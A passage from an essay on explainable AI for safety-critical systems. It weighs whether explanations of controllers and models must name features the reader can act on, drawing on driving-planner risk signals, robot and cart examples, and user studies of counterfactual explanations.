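where $p_i$ is the share of the total importance that falls on part $i$. If four parts matter equally, $H$ is 1.39. If one part has 97% of the importance and the others 1% each, $H$ is only 0.17. The second measure is how widely the importance spreads within each image. The third is how unequally it falls on the six cameras, from 0 if all count equally to 5/6 if only one counts.

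Together, the three measures ranked a plan that led to a collision above one that did not about 77% of the time (an AUROC of 0.77), averaged over three driving programs. The average was the same on scenes held back from the fitting. The number and layout of nearby objects gave an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.64, so crowded scenes do not explain the result. Flagging the riskiest tenth of the plans caught 40% to 42% of the tenth with the largest path errors, compared with 10% expected by chance.

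The scenes were recorded, so a "collision" means that the planned path overlapped an obstacle's recorded position. The calculation took about three minutes per sample for the fastest driving program and 21 minutes for the slowest. That is far too slow to help anyone in the car, but an engineer could use the results to decide which recorded drives to inspect first.

Entropy is a good warning sign, but changing it directly is not a sensible way to reduce risk. Covering the part of the view that the program relies on most could spread its attention without making the car safer.

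A defender of the criterion could fairly say that such a warning is an alarm rather than an explanation if it is only a number. But the underlying maps also show which part of which image the plan depends on, and an engineer can check whether that part deserves so much weight. Davoodi and Komeili's own paper contains useful warnings that offer nothing to act on, such as the number of steps to the nearest risky node.

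### Readers with different levers

An explanation of why Collingwood's car overturned could have three readers, each able to do something the others could not. Similarly, a robot's operator can slow it down, while its designer can change its feet, reward or training. Davoodi and Komeili suggest that their explanations could help with diagnosing controllers, which is a designer's job. A designer can use the hip angle to decide what to look for in the training, without needing to move the hip in mid-stride. The tilt of the hull, which they call "hardly actionable", can be useful in the same way. If a robot tips backwards in every fall, its designer can check whether the reward favours leaning back.

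It is better to identify the reader first and then sort the features by whether that reader can change them. Counting a feature as actionable if anyone can change it would preserve the criterion, but the operator's list would again include features that only the designer can change.

Readers in the same position also disagree. In *One counterfactual does not make an explanation*, Butz, Hommersom and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between pairs of explanations for heartburn, a car accident and a refused loan. In each pair, the researchers had marked one factor as easier to act on. The participants' own ratings did not match the researchers' in 241 of 637 answers (38%). Nobody has measured this for Davoodi and Komeili's classifications, but a similar rate of disagreement would not be surprising.

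Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, found that people also differ in how much they think a feature can change. One of their 41 participants considered any rise in income above 20% unrealistic, because it would take a new job. The researchers estimated how hard each person found it to change each feature, and offered them two ways to get a loan. People chose the one that suited the estimates made for them about 80% of the time. In a smaller pilot that used the same estimates for everyone, the figure was 36%. Robot operators might differ less, since they share a machine and often a training course, but it would be easy to ask them what they think they can change.

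Only a controller can adjust some features, such as the Acrobot's shoulder angle. But if an operator can set "shoulder upright" as a target, the angle becomes useful to the operator too. A defender of the requirement that explanations be actionable may reply that setting the target is now the action the person pictures. That is reasonable, but actionability then depends on what the control panel lets the operator set, and more features will qualify as controllers improve.

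An operator who cannot picture the manoeuvre may mistake the arm's first violent swing away from the balance point for a malfunction and press the stop button halfway through.

### What goes missing with the fixed causes

Suppose the cart is on a wet floor, where its brakes work only on every second step, starting with the second. From a speed of 3, it travels 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 units before it stops, for a total of 9, compared with 3 on a dry floor. With a gap of 6, the cart is therefore safe on the dry floor but certain to crash on the wet one.

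The linear fit gives the wet floor no weight because the floor stays wet throughout the reachable set. An engineer who reads the explanations from the wet site will learn that the cart was too fast and too close. Both are true, and a driver can act on them. But the same speed and gap were harmless elsewhere, and the engineer may retrain a good controller when the floor needed drying.

*From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) describes a smart-home system that prioritizes changes the user can control. In its example, Alice enters the living room, wants it dark and finds the lamp on. One rule turns the lamp on after 5 p.m. and another turns it on after sunset. The system rejects explanations that mention the time or the weather, since Alice controls neither, and tells her that the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty. Alice can act on that, but it doesn't help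 if she wants to stay in the room. Being told that it is after 5 p.m. would at least have pointed her to the rule she needs to edit.

Leaving out causes the reader cannot change can also make the outcome look like the reader's own doing. *The Perils of Algorithmic Recourse*, a 2024 critique of explanations that recommend changes, gives the example of an applicant who would have got a loan if they had worked full-time instead of part-time. The advice may be correct as long as the bank keeps the same model. But an applicant who hears only this will not learn what else counted against them, or whether the bank's rule was reasonable.

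Someone who audits a model most needs to know about the features a person cannot change. A regulator can use the fact that a lender's model relies on age, even though an applicant cannot. In *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup distinguish auditing a model from explanations that guide action. For guiding action, they recommend only actions that improve the real outcome as well as the prediction.

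It seems right that a list of levers need not be presented as complete. An explanation could therefore give the reader two lists, one of things to change and one of conditions to take into account, such as the wet floor. This would keep the list of levers short without hiding those conditions.

### What people prefer and what helps them

Experiments generally find that people like explanations they can act on. In Butz and colleagues' survey of 49 people, participants chose the factor they rated as easier to change in 402 of 637 choices. The preference was clear for heartburn (165 to 80) and the car accident (126 to 70), but for the loan it was small enough to be due to chance (111 to 85). People found the less actionable explanation more useful in 37% of their answers, which does not fit a rule that only actionable explanations are useful. Kirfel and Liefgreen also concluded in *What If (and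 How...)?* (2021) that actionability shapes how people perceive such explanations.

Langer and Valera (2024), in *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People’s Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, asked 138 people to imagine that five banks had rejected them for a home loan. One bank's letter gave no reason, two gave a reason such as insufficient monthly income, and two advised the applicant to earn 10% more or to borrow 10% less. People judged the bank and its decision more favourably when the letter gave a reason than when it gave none, and more favourably still when it gave advice.

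Income appeared both as a reason and as advice, so part of the benefit probably came from stating a direction and an amount, not from choosing a feature that was easier to change. People may also have liked the advice simply because it offered a better chance next time. In Langer and Valera's comparison of the two pieces of advice, people rated advice to borrow less as more actionable than advice to earn more, but they found the decision no fairer and the bank less attractive. Perhaps a smaller loan is poor advice for someone who has already chosen a house.

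Trapp and colleagues showed 17 people six puzzling scenes in automated rooms, each with a plain reason and a statement of what would have had to be different for a different outcome. Participants had no overall preference between the two kinds of explanation. They preferred the second kind when they wanted to change the situation, especially if they could act on it, and the plain reason when time was short. In dangerous situations, the operator often wants a change and has no time. The study is too small to settle whether the desire for change or the lack of time would matter more, and the participants only ranked explanations on slips of paper.

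Preference is also a poor guide to what helps. In *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022), 127 volunteers learned to predict an app's verdicts on whether drinkers were over the legal limit for driving. Some read causes ("because he drank 5 units") and others read alternatives ("if he had drunk 3 units"). Those who read alternatives were more satisfied and trusted the explanations more, but predicted new verdicts no more accurately. ACTER likewise found that people can like an explanation better without learning more from it. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) criticise the field's reliance on satisfaction ratings for similar reasons.

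Warren and colleagues also found that people understood categorical features, such as gender or a full stomach, more readily than continuous ones, such as the number of drinks. A drinker can change the number of drinks but not their gender, so the features that are easiest to understand are not always the easiest to change. They add that people who imagine how an accident could have been avoided rarely think of changing a continuous quantity such as speed. Most of the walker's features are continuous, including both hip angles. An explanation such as "the hip is swinging too fast" may therefore work better than one that gives a number, even when the feature is plainly actionable.

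Even so, a feature that people cannot change is worth showing only if it is useful in some other way. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked 796 people to judge which of two models would predict rental prices better, a task that did not require anything they could change. People who saw SHAP scores chose correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 54.8% for people who saw random numbers instead and 50.9% for people who saw explanations from one of the simpler methods, ridge regression.

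### Which purposes need actionable features

*From Explanation to Recommendation* (2022) points out that what counts as a good explanation depends on the reader, the field and the reader's goal. An explanation has to offer something to act on only if the reader wants to get a machine out of danger by changing its state. It must then include a feature the reader can change in the time available, in a direction that lowers the risk.

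| What the reader wants to do | Must the reader be able to move the feature? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Steer the machine out of danger | Yes | The cart's speed |
| Decide whether to start, wait or stay away | No | The wind around a drone |
| Notice that a plan may be unsafe | No | Entropy of the attribution map |
| Redesign or retrain the machine | No, if it points to something the designer can change | Tilt of the walker's hull |
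| Audit a model | No | An applicant's age |
| Find out why one site has more crashes | No | A wet floor |

The walker's lidar readings, which Davoodi and Komeili set aside as unhelpful, fit none of these rows well. They measure the ground, which a person might want to know about, but nobody can tell what a single reading means by itself. If a program turned the ten readings into "there is a pit half a metre ahead", the explanation would be useful, even though neither the robot nor its operator could change the ground.
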